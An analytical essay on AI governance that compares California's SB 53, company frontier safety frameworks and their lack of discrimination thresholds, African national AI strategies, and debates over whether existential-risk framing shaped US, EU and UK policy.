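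The federal government has nothing comparable to SB 53. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary pact that Trump called "almost a constitution". According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), the 308-word pact calls for developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". In December 2025 Trump had signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, but he can take states to court and threaten their federal funding.

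### Thresholds for weapons but not for discrimination

SB 53 gives legal backing to the frontier safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Under a typical framework, the developer describes a dangerous capability, such as giving a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. It designs tests for that capability and sets a threshold for the results. It then tests each new model, and if a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards before releasing the model or continuing to train it.

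Silva and Oduro say these frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination. If a test showed that a model gave Black users worse advice about housing or criminal charges, a typical framework would not require the developer to act.

Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA, which publishes AI models as well as making chips, has a framework that covers "unlawful discrimination at scale". An independent ethics committee must review any model that poses this risk. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covers harm from "ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory results. These examples show that a framework can include such rules, though not that the rules work well.

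One technical reason safety frameworks usually omit discrimination is that they cover what a model can do, while discrimination depends heavily on how somebody uses it. A language model's developer may not know that an employer is using it to sort job applications. The EU AI Act deals with this by placing duties on the company that sells the hiring system and on the employer.

But discrimination isn't too vague for a threshold. In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for spotting unfair hiring, which compares the success rates of two groups:

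impact ratio = success rate of the less successful group / success rate of the more successful group.

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a model recommends 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 equally qualified women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and a framework could require the developer to investigate before release. A model could pass this test and still treat people unfairly in practice, because the test would catch only some kinds of discrimination. Tests for biological weapons can also fail to reflect what happens in practice, as the trial with novices in a real laboratory showed when AI help made little difference.

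Companies build tests for the dangers their safety frameworks cover, and Silva and Oduro argue that these tests then influence which research gets funded and published. California now requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, so the law also partly determines which dangers the frameworks cover.

### Development first

Most African governments have had little part in writing these rules, and they start from different priorities. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and official statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated how much each strategy emphasised economic development and how much it dealt with safety.

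All 14 strategies scored "high" for development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored "high" for safety, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored "low". Nigeria links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, sees missing the benefits of AI as the great danger, and said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

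When African governments discuss AI safety, they usually mean disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these *proximate* risks, and contrast them with *structural* ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They found that governments paid little attention to structural risks. They suggest this is partly because victims of disinformation can complain to politicians, and may be politicians themselves, whereas a gradual loss of national independence harms nobody in particular.

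Their own evidence suggests that the neglect is less complete than they conclude. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, which sound much like the technological dependence and concentration of power that they classify as structural. The ratings also depend on their judgement of each document, and a government may not carry out even an excellent chapter on risk. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored "medium-high" for safety, but its leaders' speeches scored "low".

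Iluobe and Selvan dispute the claim that safety is a luxury for countries that still lack reliable electricity. They argue that disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm, and that decisions about infrastructure and suppliers are hard to reverse. Their argument is persuasive for immediate risks but less so for loss of control, because a finance minister in Benin can do almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

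African governments could do more about that together, by taking part in the bodies that write the tests. Kenya is the only African member of the international network. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere often don't transfer well to African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages. The chatbots that failed Spanish-speaking voters in Texas had a similar weakness. Testing that a model refuses dangerous requests in English gives little assurance that it will refuse them in Hausa or Amharic.

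### Did the framing cause any of this?

Silva and Oduro argue that the safety movement's money and political influence shifted governments' attention from harm to the public towards existential threats. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, make a similar claim. They mention Ursula von der Leyen repeating the Statement on AI Risk, Bengio's appointment to lead a working group on the EU's code of practice, and SB 1047. To show that the framing changed a rule, they would need reason to think the rule would have been different without it.

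The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and the bill's definition of harm closely followed the group's concerns. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the bill's aim as preventing catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Without people who feared such models, probably no one would have written the bill.

AI companies and investors lobbied hard against the bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he gave a reason that critics of extinction talk might have given. He complained that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for important decisions, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Fear of catastrophe also determined the subject of SB 53, which he signed a year later. It covers much the same dangers but requires much less, partly because of the industry's opposition.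 Developers have to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but don't have to hire auditors or build in a means of shutting a model down.

The law didn't stop the state from addressing present harms, since Newsom signed SB 243 two weeks later. But on the same day he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have required human oversight when employers use software to discipline or fire workers. He thought it was too broad and too burdensome for businesses. Nothing in his explanation suggests that Californian workers lost because the opponents of superintelligence won, though a critic could fairly point out that both happened.

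In Europe the framing probably added rules to the AI Act without removing any. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, already covered hiring and lending but had nothing on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules on systemic risk and kept those on discrimination. The code of practice supports Bareis and colleagues better, because its drafters took discrimination off the main list of risks but left loss of control on it. But the final list resembles frameworks that companies had already written, so the companies' wish to avoid extra work could explain the change just as well as Bengio's influence.

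The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because technical standards weren't ready and the rules would be costly for European companies. The proposal left the duties on systemic risk in place, so it can also look like a decision to put preventing catastrophe ahead of preventing discrimination. But the Commission's reasons were about industrial policy and didn't depend on concern about extinction.

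American policy is the clearest case of an election changing the rules. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Trump then removed diversity programmes from the whole government, including agencies that have nothing to do with AI. He later called the danger of extinction a hoax, so he didn't cut work on discrimination to make room for work on extinction. Bareis and colleagues are wrong to suggest that Vance's ties to technology investors helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, because in Paris he was trying to move policy away from it.

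The warnings are more likely to have led to the voluntary pact of September 2026. Trump brought the companies together after a summer of attacks by AI agents and less than three weeks after Coxon's resignation. The warnings may have persuaded him to act publicly, but he kept the agreement voluntary because he wanted to beat China and protect the AI boom.

Britain is the critics' best evidence, because its government dropped bias from the institute's remit on the grounds that other risks were more serious. Hinton had ranked the dangers the same way in 2023. But Kyle's list also included fraud and child abuse, which few people would call existential. He made the announcement within days of Vance's speech, when his government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. Those motives could explain why he removed the words "safety" and "bias" together, but not why he kept loss of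 control in the remit, since Vance had shown no interest in it. The warnings in Bengio's report probably influenced that decision.
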